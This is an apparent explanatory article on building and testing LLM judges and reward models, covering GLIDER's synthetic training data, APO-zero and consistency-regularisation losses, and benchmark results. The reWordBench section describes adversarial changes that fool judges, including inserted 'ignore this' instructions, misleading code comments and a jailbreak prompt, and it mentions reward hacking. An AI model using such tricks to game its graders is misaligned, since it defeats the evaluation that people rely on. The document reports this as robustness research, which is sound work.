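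To cover both schemes, Kim and colleagues trained one model on 100,000 pointwise examples and another on 200,000 pairwise examples. They then merged the two using a more elaborate variant of weight averaging. The simplest version is θ = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p, where θ_d and θ_p are the weights of the pointwise and pairwise models and α sets the balance between them.

Like GLIDER, Flow Judge starts from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Its model card, Flow AI's *Flow Judge v0.1*, gives the full prompt. The prompt begins with a short statement of the task, followed by the inputs, the output, the criterion, the rubric, six instructions and the reply format. It can include several inputs, each in its own pair of tags.

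| | Prometheus 2 | Flow Judge | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Instruction, one or two responses, reference answer | Any number of named inputs, one output | Any fields, under any tag names |
| Part graded | The response | The output | Whichever tag the criterion names |
| Rubric | Scores 1–5, or none in pairwise mode | Two, three or five score levels | Two, three or five score levels |
| Reply | Feedback, score | Feedback, score | Reasoning, key phrases, score |

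In the revenue example, a Prometheus 2 user would have to put the table inside the instruction, because the prompt has no separate place for evidence. A Flow Judge user could supply it as a named input. GLIDER's model card, also by Deshpande and colleagues, suggests a "context" tag for retrieved documents, which would also suit a table.

Flow Judge was trained on only 3,594 examples, and Flow AI acknowledges that none include long contexts or structured formats such as JSON, which are harder to generate. The company's technical report, *Flow Judge*, describes 31 metrics, each with rubrics for three scales. Language models adapted these metrics to 14 fields, such as law and logistics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the candidate examples independently, and the company discarded those with completely opposing scores.

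### Generating the examples

Deshpande and colleagues listed 685 domains, from accounting to beekeeping, and 183 metrics, such as accuracy, clarity and fairness. Some of the metrics, such as grit and self-esteem, are strange things to look for in a text, and the definition of scalability refers to stress tests. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to turn each metric into a criterion that a text could meet.

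A pointwise example took shape in these steps:

1. A script took a metric and a domain, then randomly chose a scoring scale (0–1, 1–3 or 1–5), a target score and a length.
2. It chose one of 15 combinations of four fields: input, output, context and reference answer. It also drew a name for each field's tag from a list of 15.
3. It picked the field to grade, which could be the context or the reference answer instead of the output.
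4. Llama wrote a pass criterion of at most two short sentences, a rubric, the contents of the fields, and bullet-point reasoning for the target score.
5. In the same reply, Llama wrote an incorrect score with incorrect reasoning. The prompt asked for reasoning that was coherent but looked like the work of a bad annotator.

Suppose the domain is accounting, the metric is accuracy, the scale is 0–1 and the target score is 0. Llama might then produce something like the revenue example. The correct reasoning would be that revenue fell from 150 to 135 in Q3, while the incorrect reasoning might be that the answer deserves a 1 because "revenue climbs from 120 to 150".

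The random tags are meant to keep the judge from relying on a fixed label for the text it grades. However, the script as printed splits the list of fields only at the word "and", so an example with three or four fields can end up with two or three to grade at once.

For some domains, the script requested code instead of prose. The paper lists nearly 30 of these, including software engineering, cryptography and, surprisingly, the ethics of artificial intelligence. If Llama wrote equally many examples for every domain, the listed domains would account for about 4% of the data. This estimate is rough because Deshpande and colleagues call the list incomplete and don't report how many examples contained code.

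Llama wrote the pairwise examples in a similar way. Each had two outputs of different quality and a criterion, such as whether output 1 was more coherent than output 2, with a 0/1 rubric. This turns a comparison into a binary judgement, so GLIDER doesn't need a second model for pairwise grading. Other examples combined several metrics in one criterion.

### Checking and filtering them

Llama 3.1 70B also checked the examples. Prompted to act as an experienced data curator, it reread each one and rewrote any score or reasoning it judged wrong. This can catch slips, but a model may repeat its own misreadings. If it wrongly assigned 150 to Q3 when writing an example, it could easily do so again when checking it.

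The researchers then scanned the data themselves and removed 18,258 examples, nearly 14.6% of the total. These contained duplicates, non-integer scores, Markdown, or special characters in the criterion or rubric. That would mean Llama generated about 125,000 examples, of which about 107,000 remained.

Three annotators then checked a random sample of 100 examples. They considered the rubric unambiguous in 88% of cases and the "correct" score the best choice in 87%. So perhaps one in eight of the scores GLIDER learned to imitate was wrong or at least debatable, although a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

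For each example, Llama also listed "highlights", the words or phrases that most influenced the verdict. These had to come from the text being graded, not from the criterion or rubric.

Finally, Deshpande and colleagues added 11,200 examples from eight existing datasets, along with a second version of them with the domain and setting changed. These include 2,500 examples from MOCHA, a set of human ratings of answers to reading-comprehension questions, and 2,000 from FinQA, a set of questions about company reports with text and tables. The others mostly concern toxic language, safety and helpfulness. FinQA is the most obvious source of tables, but its 2,000 examples make up less than 2% of the whole collection.

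### The criteria that contained tables

During filtering, the researchers kept examples with "tables or any other structured data" in the criterion or rubric. They print none of these examples, but such a rubric might look like this:

```
Score, Figures correct, Peak quarter named
0, Fewer than three, No
1, All three, Yes
```

To apply it, the judge must match each cell to its column and combine the cells in a row.

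Deshpande and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping such examples. First, users might ask a language model to write their criteria, and training on model-written criteria would make the judge familiar with their tone and format. Second, Flow Judge and Prometheus 2 were not robust to structured data, and the researchers wanted GLIDER to avoid this weakness.

The reason about generated criteria is sensible, but it conflicts with another part of the recipe. Language models often write tables in Markdown, yet the researchers told Llama not to use Markdown and then removed examples that contained it. The remaining tables were therefore probably in other formats, such as columns separated by commas or spaces. A user who asks a chatbot for a rubric today could easily get a Markdown table, the format the researchers tried to exclude.

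The two-sentence limit on pass criteria also leaves little room for a table, so most of the tables were probably in the rubrics. The researchers don't say how many tables there were, and it could have been thousands or a few dozen.

### Supervised fine-tuning and APO-zero

Training had two phases, which together took about 5 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct verdicts, including the reasoning, highlights and score. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the correct verdict, the standard loss is

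L_CE = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model assigns to the next token. The loss, known as cross-entropy, falls as the correct verdict becomes more probable. The researchers went through the data only once in this phase, to limit overfitting and preserve what the model already knew.

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the correct verdict. The second phase also uses the incorrect one, with a method from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. It begins with a quantity called the reward, which measures how much more probable a verdict y has become since the start of the phase:

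r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the phase, so every reward is 0 at first. A positive reward means that the verdict has become more probable. The constant β, which was 0.1 for GLIDER, sets the scale. The loss, called APO-zero, is

L_APO-zero = −σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

where r⁺ is the reward of the correct verdict, r⁻ is the reward of the incorrect one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering this loss means making the correct verdict more probable, the incorrect one less probable, or both.

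Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a more common method, uses the loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), which depends only on the difference between the rewards. The table shows why this can matter.

| Change since the start | r⁺ | r⁻ | DPO loss | APO-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Correct verdict more probable, incorrect one less | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Both less probable, the incorrect one more so | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 |

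DPO treats the last two rows as equally good, even though the correct verdict has become less probable in the last one. APO-zero favours the middle row. (A reward of 1 is not extreme for a long verdict. Over 200 tokens, it requires each token to become about 5% more probable on average.)

APO-zero makes sense only if the preferred text is better than what the model would write itself. When it is worse, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend another version, APO-down. GLIDER's training data probably met the condition for APO-zero, because a model about 18 times GLIDER's size wrote the correct verdicts.

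Deshpande and colleagues chose APO-zero because their synthetic data contained errors. They cite D'Oosterlinck and colleagues for its robustness to noise, but that paper's main experiments compare different sources of preference pairs, not different shares of wrong labels. The closest support is that each verdict's influence is proportional to σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is largest when the reward r is 0 and shrinks as r moves away from 0. Other researchers have suggested that this kind of scaling makes training more robust. An incorrectly labelled example would therefore eventually stop influencing the model, though it would still do some damage first.

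GLIDER's loss in this phase also includes the cross-entropy term from the first phase, with a weight of 1:

L = L_APO-zero + L_CE

The added cross-entropy term keeps the model close to the verdicts labelled correct, but it doesn't fade as the APO-zero term does. If one of those verdicts is wrong, the cross-entropy term keeps reinforcing it, so the combined loss may be less robust to noise than APO-zero alone.

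D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results also suggest that the pairs matter as much as the loss. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers, each paired with a version that GPT-4 Turbo had lightly revised. APO-zero raised the model's best score on a general benchmark by 7.65 points, compared with 0.55 for DPO. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer instead, APO-zero lowered the best score by 1.70 points, probably because the answers now differed in many irrelevant ways. GLIDER's pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning could have the same problem, and the model might partly learn to avoid the style of a "bad annotator" instead of the mistake.

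### Results against the earlier judges

The first set of results shows how closely pointwise scores correlate with reference ratings. FLASK contains responses with detailed criteria, and BigGen Bench covers 77 tasks. Feedback Bench comes from the Prometheus team and resembles Prometheus's training data. SummEval contains news article summaries rated on four qualities.

| Judge | BigGen Bench | FLASK | Feedback Bench | SummEval | Average |
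|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.810 | 0.451 | 0.548 |
| GLIDER | 0.604 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.437 | 0.534 |
| GLIDER without highlights | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.759 | 0.385 | 0.480 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.524 | 0.555 | 0.898 | 0.307 | 0.458 |
| Flow Judge | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.787 | 0.326 | 0.422 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.392 | 0.545 | 0.882 | 0.194 | 0.370 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untuned | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.731 | 0.235 | 0.328 |

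(The SummEval column is the mean over the four qualities, each of which counts separately towards the average.)

Training clearly improved the model. GLIDER's average was 0.206 higher than the untuned model's and 0.112 higher than that of Flow Judge, which has the same base model. GLIDER's lead over GPT-4o on FLASK is smaller than the 0.01 margin of error that Deshpande and colleagues give for GLIDER, though they emphasise this lead.

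The second set tests pairwise and binary judgements. LiveBench contains instructions whose requirements can be checked with simple rules, such as including certain words. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and some of its questions involve coding.

| Judge | LiveBench | MT-Bench | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.893 | 0.850 |
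| GLIDER | 0.654 | 0.628 | 0.888 | 0.784 |
| GLIDER without highlights | 0.542 | 0.577 | 0.904 | 0.778 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | not tested | 0.551 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Flow Judge | 0.592 | 0.549 | 0.657 | 0.728 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | not tested | 0.504 | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untuned | 0.344 | 0.223 | 0.759 | 0.693 |

These figures are F1 scores. GLIDER was again the best of the specialised judges in this comparison, though still far behind GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

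The reasoning column is the most relevant to structured input. Flow Judge, whose training included no mathematics or code, fell 10 points below the untuned model, while GLIDER rose 13 points above it. This is consistent with judges benefiting from code in their training data. But GLIDER was also trained on about 30 times as many examples, with a second training phase and different outside data, and any of these could explain the difference.

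Deshpande and colleagues also report that human annotators agreed with GLIDER 91.3% of the time. Three annotators reviewed 100 of its outputs and decided whether the score, reasoning and highlights were right. This figure isn't comparable with agreement between separate ratings, because judging an existing verdict is easier than reaching one independently, and a fluent explanation may persuade the annotators.

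### Highlights and underspecified criteria

The researchers trained one version of GLIDER without highlights, the only part of the recipe they removed for a direct comparison. Highlights raised the pointwise average from 0.480 to 0.534, a gain equal to about half of GLIDER's lead over Flow Judge. The largest gains were on BigGen Bench (0.114) and LiveBench (0.112). The effect on RewardBench was small, and the score for reasoning was slightly higher without highlights.

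One explanation is that copying out the important phrases directs the model's attention to them just before it gives a score. This seems most useful when a criterion has several parts, as in LiveBench. A phrase may not be enough for a table, because the highlight "135" doesn't show which quarter or quantity the number belongs to. GLIDER also sometimes highlights words from the prompt instead of the output.

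GLIDER can apply a precise criterion even when the context contradicts common knowledge. In one example, the context names George R. R. Martin as the author of the Harry Potter books, the output names J. K. Rowling, and the criterion is whether the output follows the context. GLIDER correctly found that it didn't. A judge needs the same ability to check a claim against a table whose figures differ from those it learned in training.

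GLIDER did worse on an underspecified criterion, which required that the text contain no misinformation. The output it evaluated was a question in Turkish asking whether a medicine is given to children under 11. Such a question makes no claim that could be false, but the rubric didn't cover this case. GLIDER treated the age in the question as an unsupported medical claim and also marked the wording's uncertainty as a fault.

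Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to training data with over-specified criteria. Their prompt told Llama to write rubrics that required no assumptions, so few of GLIDER's training rubrics had gaps. They advise users to run a simple criterion first, look at the failures and then add instructions for neutral cases. The revenue rubric also needs such an instruction, since it doesn't cover summaries that make no statement about revenue.

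### Were the earlier judges bad at structured data?

Deshpande and colleagues say that GLIDER handles structured data better than Flow Judge, but none of their benchmarks tests tables or JSON separately, either in the criteria or in the material to be graded. They also report no experiment that gives Flow Judge or Prometheus 2 the same rubric both as prose and as a table. The eight benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used for Prometheus 2 don't test structured data separately either. The claim may be true, but the published results neither support nor refute it.

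Flow AI tested Flow Judge on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which people had marked unsupported statements. One part contains texts based on JSON records, and judges had to decide whether each text was faithful to its record.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.994 | 0.569 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untuned | 0.356 | 1.000 | 0.525 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.447 |
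| Flow Judge | 0.541 | 0.249 | 0.341 |

Precision is the share of accepted texts that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful texts that the judge accepted. Flow Judge's F1 is the lowest of the four and well below its base model's. Flow AI had expected a weak result because the model lacked structured training data.

However, F1 is misleading here. The untuned model's recall of 1.000 with such low precision suggests that it accepted almost every text. If so, about 35.6% of the texts were faithful, and accepting every text without checking the records would also give an F1 of 0.525. On that assumption, Flow Judge rejected about 88% of the unfaithful texts, and its balanced accuracy was about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the untuned model and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini.

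Training made Flow Judge much stricter but no worse at telling faithful texts from unfaithful ones, though it was still close to guessing. For RAGTruth's news summaries, which involve only prose, the same calculation gives Flow Judge a balanced accuracy of about 0.63. That is only slightly better than its result on JSON, and the texts differ in more than format. Flow Judge was weak on structured data, but so were larger models in the same test, and a lack of JSON in training may explain only part of that weakness.

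This test also concerns structured evidence, whereas Deshpande and colleagues kept tables in criteria and rubrics. A judge could read a JSON record correctly and still misread a rubric formatted as a table, or the reverse.

There is still a case for training on structured criteria, because fine-tuning a small model on prose rubrics alone might make it less flexible. Adding examples with tables could prevent this with little extra effort. But Phi-3.5-mini had probably been trained on many tables before any judge training, so a few more may add nothing. Larger general models may need them even less. Gemma 4 31B, for example, did well in Horn and Keuper's test of extracted tables, although that test used a plain rubric.

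### An ablation that could settle the question

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes, as the researchers did with highlights. For tables, the first step would be to count the examples with a table in the criterion or rubric. The next would be to train three versions of the judge from the same base model, with the same settings and number of examples:

- **Tables kept:** the original training data.
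- **Tables rewritten:** the same examples, with every table in a criterion or rubric converted to prose.
- **Tables replaced:** other examples in place of those with tables, matched for domain, metric, scale and score.

Rubrics with tables may also be longer or more precise than others, so a gain from keeping them could come from their content instead of their layout. The rewritten version is needed to distinguish these two causes.

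The test set would contain rubrics that people had written in two forms, one as a list and one as a table, with identical meaning. The results might look like these invented accuracies:

| Training data | Rubric as a list | Rubric as a table | Loss from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables kept | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Tables rewritten | 80% | 71% | 9 points |
| Tables replaced | 77% | 68% | 9 points |

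Here, training on tables would have reduced the loss from 9 points to 2. The content of the rubrics would have had a separate effect of 3 points in both formats. If all three versions lost 9 points, the training examples would have been either useless for this purpose or too few to matter. The researchers could find out which by adding more tables and testing again.

A second test should put the table in the context and keep the rubric in prose, because training on structured rubrics might not help a judge read structured evidence. Some test tables should be in Markdown, which the original recipe was meant to exclude. Code should have its own ablation, because removing tables would not show whether the code examples helped.

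The test set would have to be fairly large. If only one of two judges is correct on 15% of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points, so a 7-point effect should be detectable but a 1-point effect would not. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version should be trained several times. At 5 hours per run, training all three versions five times would take about 75 hours on the same eight processors. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, and another team could generate similar data from the published prompts.

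The comparison should also include using ordinary software to convert table rubrics into lists before the judge reads them, which requires no new training. In the invented results, this would recover all 9 points for the judge trained on rewritten tables. Training on tables would then be worthwhile mainly for rubrics that software can't convert reliably, such as those with merged cells or missing headers.

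## Training a judge to give the same score to equivalent inputs

GLIDER's developers tried to make their judge robust by training it on varied examples, including some with tables. Another approach, called consistency regularisation, is to give the model two equivalent versions of an input and penalise it when the scores differ.

Suppose a judge grades the summary "Revenue rose every quarter" against the revenue table, once in Markdown and once in CSV. Ordinary training requires a correct score for each version, but a developer can apply the consistency penalty to tables that nobody has graded, because the two scores should match whatever the correct score is. Software can convert a simple table between formats exactly, so these pairs are easy to produce.

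### Reward models and judges

Much of the evidence for this method comes from reward models. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score for the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train chat models, by making high-scoring responses more probable, and for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers regardless of content, a chat model trained on those scores will learn to write long answers, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

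Findings about reward models only partly apply to judges. Developers build both from language models, so both may react to the same superficial features. But a typical reward model writes no reasoning before its score and receives no rubric, because it learned its standard of quality during training. Experiments on such models therefore can't show whether a judge would give the same score with a reworded rubric.

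The training method also needs some adapting because it subtracts one score from another, whereas a judge returns text. One option is to compare the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. If it gives the score 0 a probability of 0.9 with the Markdown table and 0.6 with the CSV table, a developer could penalise the difference even though 0 is the more likely score both times. This is harder when the judge writes its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on that reasoning.

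### Twenty-eight ways to change an input

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how well reward models withstand changes that shouldn't affect which response is better. They started from RewardBench, where each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and applied 28 transformations in three families:

- Nine controlled changes use fixed templates. They put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, add spaces around punctuation, or append a random Twitter handle, a web address or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Two insert the better response before or after the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and two encode the prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher.
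- Ten naturalistic changes imitate noise in real use. They include a paraphrase by a language model, repeated translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, lookalike letters from other alphabets, five kinds of typing error and the deletion of a word.
- Nine targeted changes apply to one kind of material: four to Python code, one to mathematics and four to safety questions. The safety changes add jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model abandon its safety rules.

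The first change to code shortens variable names and removes unnecessary spaces. The second adds the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs, while the third adds "# bad" to the better program and "# good" to the worse one. The fourth pastes each program after the end of the other, where it never runs. For the mathematics change, Wu and colleagues swapped the two answer formats in RewardBench, where every right answer appears in a LaTeX box and every wrong one under the heading "# Answer".

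The researchers measured how often a model still scored the better response higher. Quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, but if both responses have them, the ranking should stay the same.

The test covered seven reward models and three judges that choose between two responses, all leading models in RewardBench's December 2024 ranking. The table shows the percentage of pairs that three models from Skywork ranked correctly before and after each change.

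| Change | Reward model, 8B | Judge, 8B | Judge, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91 → 87 | 89 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Better response inserted before the prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 79 | 95 → 81 |
| Prompt in a 13-letter-shift cipher | 91 → 66 | 92 → 77 | 95 → 86 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 95 → 80 | 97 → 83 |
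| Code shortened | 93 → 91 | 97 → 88 | 99 → 96 |
| "# bad" in both programs | 93 → 93 | 97 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93 → 22 | 97 → 21 | 99 → 42 |
| Other program pasted after the end | 93 → 15 | 97 → 62 | 99 → 49 |

Misleading "good" and "bad" comments pushed eight of the ten models below chance. Even a paraphrase lowered the accuracy of the 8B reward model by 16 points and that of the 70B judge by 10. Some weaknesses appeared in only one model. One jailbreak prompt, which asks the model to play an amoral character, cut the accuracy of a 70B judge from Meta from 91% to 8%, while Skywork's 70B judge fell only from 92% to 89%.

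The three judges were therefore affected too, which is the best reason to think that the problem extends beyond reward models. But Wu and colleagues read the judges' verdicts from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", so the test is weak evidence about judges that reason at length first. All ten models are also old by now. A newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was largely robust to misleading comments in Berman and colleagues' test of physics simulations.

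Rankings can also hide part of the effect. If "# bad" lowers both programs' scores equally, the better one still ranks higher. Wu and colleagues found that some changes with little effect on accuracy still moved the scores drastically.

### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with human ratings. They then trained on the original and the paraphrase together, with this loss averaged over the data:

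L = (R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt, y the response, ỹ a paraphrase of y, s the human score and R the reward model's score. The first term penalises distance from the human score, and the second penalises a difference between the scores for y and ỹ. The constant α sets the weight of the second term and was 10 in the main experiments.

Suppose the human score is 4.

| Score for the original | Score for the paraphrase | First term | Second term | Loss |
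|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 10 × 1² = 10 | 10 |
| 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 | 0.14 |

The first row would have the lower loss without the second term, because its score for the original is exactly right. The second term makes training strongly favour the second row.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, adding the paraphrase as one more training example with the same human score. Comparing the two methods separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra data. The next table gives accuracy on the original and changed RewardBench items.

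| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the accuracy loss in all four parts, and by more than the extra examples did. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, the loss fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points.

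However, more than half of that improvement comes from a lower starting point, since the model with the penalty scored 4.2 points lower on the original items and 3.6 points higher on the changed ones. On Safety, it scored lower on both. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the changed items is the better guide to quality, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. The swapped answer formats support this, since a model can do well on the original mathematics items by preferring boxed answers. Even so, 57.7% on Chat Hard is not far above guessing.

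Surprisingly, training on paraphrases also helped with other changes. Excluding paraphrases, the average loss fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points on Chat Hard and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning, although HelpSteer2 isn't a dataset of code or mathematics. Raising α also made the model more robust to the inserted "ignore this" text, which is nothing like a paraphrase. Yet on Chat Hard, the loss caused by paraphrases barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after). The penalty may have made the model less responsive to wording in general, rather than better at recognising when two texts mean the same thing.

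Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. Responses chosen by the model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen by the standard model. The comparisons were judged by Llama 3 70B, the same model that wrote the training paraphrases, and there was no human evaluation.

None of the 28 changes converts a table from one format to another, so these results don't show that training on paraphrases would help a judge read CSV as well as it reads Markdown. A direct test would keep the same loss but replace the paraphrase with the same table in another format.

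### Why invariance alone is not enough

A model can avoid the consistency penalty by giving every input the same score. In the example above, a model that always returned 3 would have a loss of 1, compared with 10 for the accurate but inconsistent model. The first term of the loss discourages this, but it can only train the model to make distinctions that matter in the training data.

With tables, there is a particular risk that the judge learns to match its scores by relying less on the table. This may be the easiest way to match them if the training data contain thousands of tables in two formats but few cases in which a single cell decides the verdict. The judge might then reject "Revenue rose every quarter" in every format, and still reject it after someone changes the Q3 figure from 135 to 165, which makes the claim true.

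Harmless and important edits can look almost identical:

| Version of the table | Rows in order | Correct score for "Revenue rose every quarter" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Q1 120, Q2 150, Q3 135 | 0 |
| Last two rows reordered | Q1 120, Q3 135, Q2 150 | 0 |
| Last two figures exchanged | Q1 120, Q2 135, Q3 150 | 1 |

In the last two versions, the figures appear in the same order, and only the labels beside them differ. A judge trained only to ignore the order of rows could learn to ignore which label belongs to which figure. Its training should also include pairs like the first and third versions, with a penalty for giving both the same score.

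Some training pairs should change a cell without changing the verdict, though. If the Q3 figure falls from 135 to 130, the summary is still false and the score should stay at 0. Without such pairs, a judge could learn to react to any edit instead of checking the claim.

### Crome's two kinds of training pair

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of training in a method called Crome. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) first lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of those qualities.

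For example, two answers about the revenue table might differ in a quality that matters. The question is "How did revenue develop?" The original answer is "It rose to 150 in Q2 and fell to 135 in Q3," and the rewritten answer is "It rose to 150 in Q2 and to 165 in Q3." The reward model has to score the original higher.

For the second kind of pair, Crome keeps both answers but replaces the question with an unrelated one, such as "How do I repot a cactus?" Neither answer is useful now, so the reward model should score them equally. These pairs are meant to stop the model from rewarding features that merely tend to accompany quality. For example, if a more accurate answer is also longer, the first kind of pair could teach the model to reward length. With the cactus question, accuracy about revenue no longer matters, and the extra length should not raise the score.

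Let d be the first answer's score minus the second's. If the first answer is better, the loss is −log σ(d), where σ is the same function as in GLIDER's loss. For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

| Difference d | Loss if the first answer is better | Loss if the answers should tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

A gap of 2 is therefore good for the first kind of pair and bad for the second. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the tie loss, which would reward differences between tied answers. Its description makes clear that the aim is the opposite.)

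Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons to the training data. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model and pairwise grading, average accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% for standard training, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). With Qwen2.5 7B, however, Crome scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard (61.7% against 64.8%).

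Wu and colleagues had not released their benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues recreated 23 of the transformations. Crome did best on 21 of them in the main experiment. They also repeated the training with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, writing the pairs:

| Training | Original items | Changed items | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
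| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

Crome was more accurate than RRM on both sets, but it lost almost as much accuracy when the inputs changed. Its advantage here is mostly better judgement overall, with little extra robustness.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that every version trained with tied pairs was more robust than the version trained on quality differences alone. They did not train a version on tied pairs alone, so we can't tell from this experiment how far such a model would learn to ignore content. The case for including quality differences depends on the argument about changed cells and on Crome's results as a whole.

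One version used paraphrases as tied pairs, much as Wu and colleagues did. Srivastava and colleagues object that a paraphrase may change a fact by accident, which would train the model to treat that fact as unimportant. Another version, which rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its style, was the most robust on the changed items. The version with unrelated questions was the most accurate on the original RewardBench.

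Tables make it easier to avoid accidental changes. A script can edit one cell, check again whether revenue rose every quarter and assign the correct score without a language model. This only works for claims that software can check, but it would supply exact examples of edits that should change the score and edits that shouldn't.

### Consistency training for judges

*FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge that writes its own verdicts and learns consistency in stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches it to follow the evaluation rules, and direct preference optimisation then discourages it from relying on length, position or formatting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards good verdicts instead of supplying one to copy. This last stage is meant to make pointwise and pairwise grading agree, so that a judge that gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 3 also chooses A when it compares them directly.

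The 8B version's pointwise and pairwise grades were 65.5% consistent on the project's own benchmark. If that figure is the share of cases in which the two verdicts match, about a third still conflicted, even though the training explicitly aimed for consistency. Tied pointwise scores might explain some of the conflicts.

Judges also need this training for rubrics, since Roy and colleagues found that paraphrasing a criterion can change a judge's scores. Safety judges, which decide whether a model's output or behaviour breaks a policy, have the same problem. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four judges were about as sensitive to cosmetic rewrites of a policy as to real changes in its meaning, and proposes training for invariance as future work.

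In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tried training a judge to give equivalent inputs the same score. They cite earlier tests in which stylistic changes alone moved a safety judge's false-negative rate by up to 0.24. If a false negative is a harmful response that the judge passes as safe, a judge could, for example, miss 10 of 100 harmful responses under one wording and 34 under another.

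Chen and colleagues' method has two parts. The first generates a separate rubric for each training example from the prompt, the response and the correct label, so that the judge doesn't memorise one template. The second orders the training material in a curriculum, which they describe as exposing the judge to progressively more diverse rubric wording. The paper's title suggests that the early rubrics are dependable and the later ones more freely worded.

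The only detailed figures come from a third-party summary, Papernotes' *Reliable to Expressive*. According to the summary, the trained 12-billion-parameter judge is more than 94% accurate with each of three very different rubric styles, varies by only 0.76 between them (presumably in percentage points), and is much more stable than judges with 20 and 30 billion parameters. These results look promising, but they are second-hand and concern safety, so they are weak evidence about rubrics for tables or code.

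Generating rubrics from the correct label also risks revealing that label to the judge. If a response contains a dangerous instruction and the label is "unsafe", the generated rubric may mention that instruction. Rubrics for safe responses may sound different, and the judge could learn to guess the label from the rubric's tone. Bagaria and colleagues' classifier predicted a judge's verdicts from the requirement alone, which shows that rubric text can contain such clues.

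Stable accuracy across three styles also doesn't prove that the judge follows the rubric. If the correct label is the same in every style, a judge could ignore the rubric, apply its own standard of harm and still be stable. Training and testing therefore need rubrics that differ in meaning as well as wording. For example, one policy might allow a pharmacy's chatbot to state the maximum dose of a medicine, while another forbids all advice on doses. A reply that states the maximum dose should pass under the first and fail under the second, however either is worded.

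## Testing a judge across input formats

Anyone who can prompt a judge can test how well it handles different formats, no matter how its developers trained it. The test has to cover both invariance and sensitivity.

1. Collect items with known correct verdicts, about half of them passes. Each verdict should depend on something specific in the material, such as a single cell.
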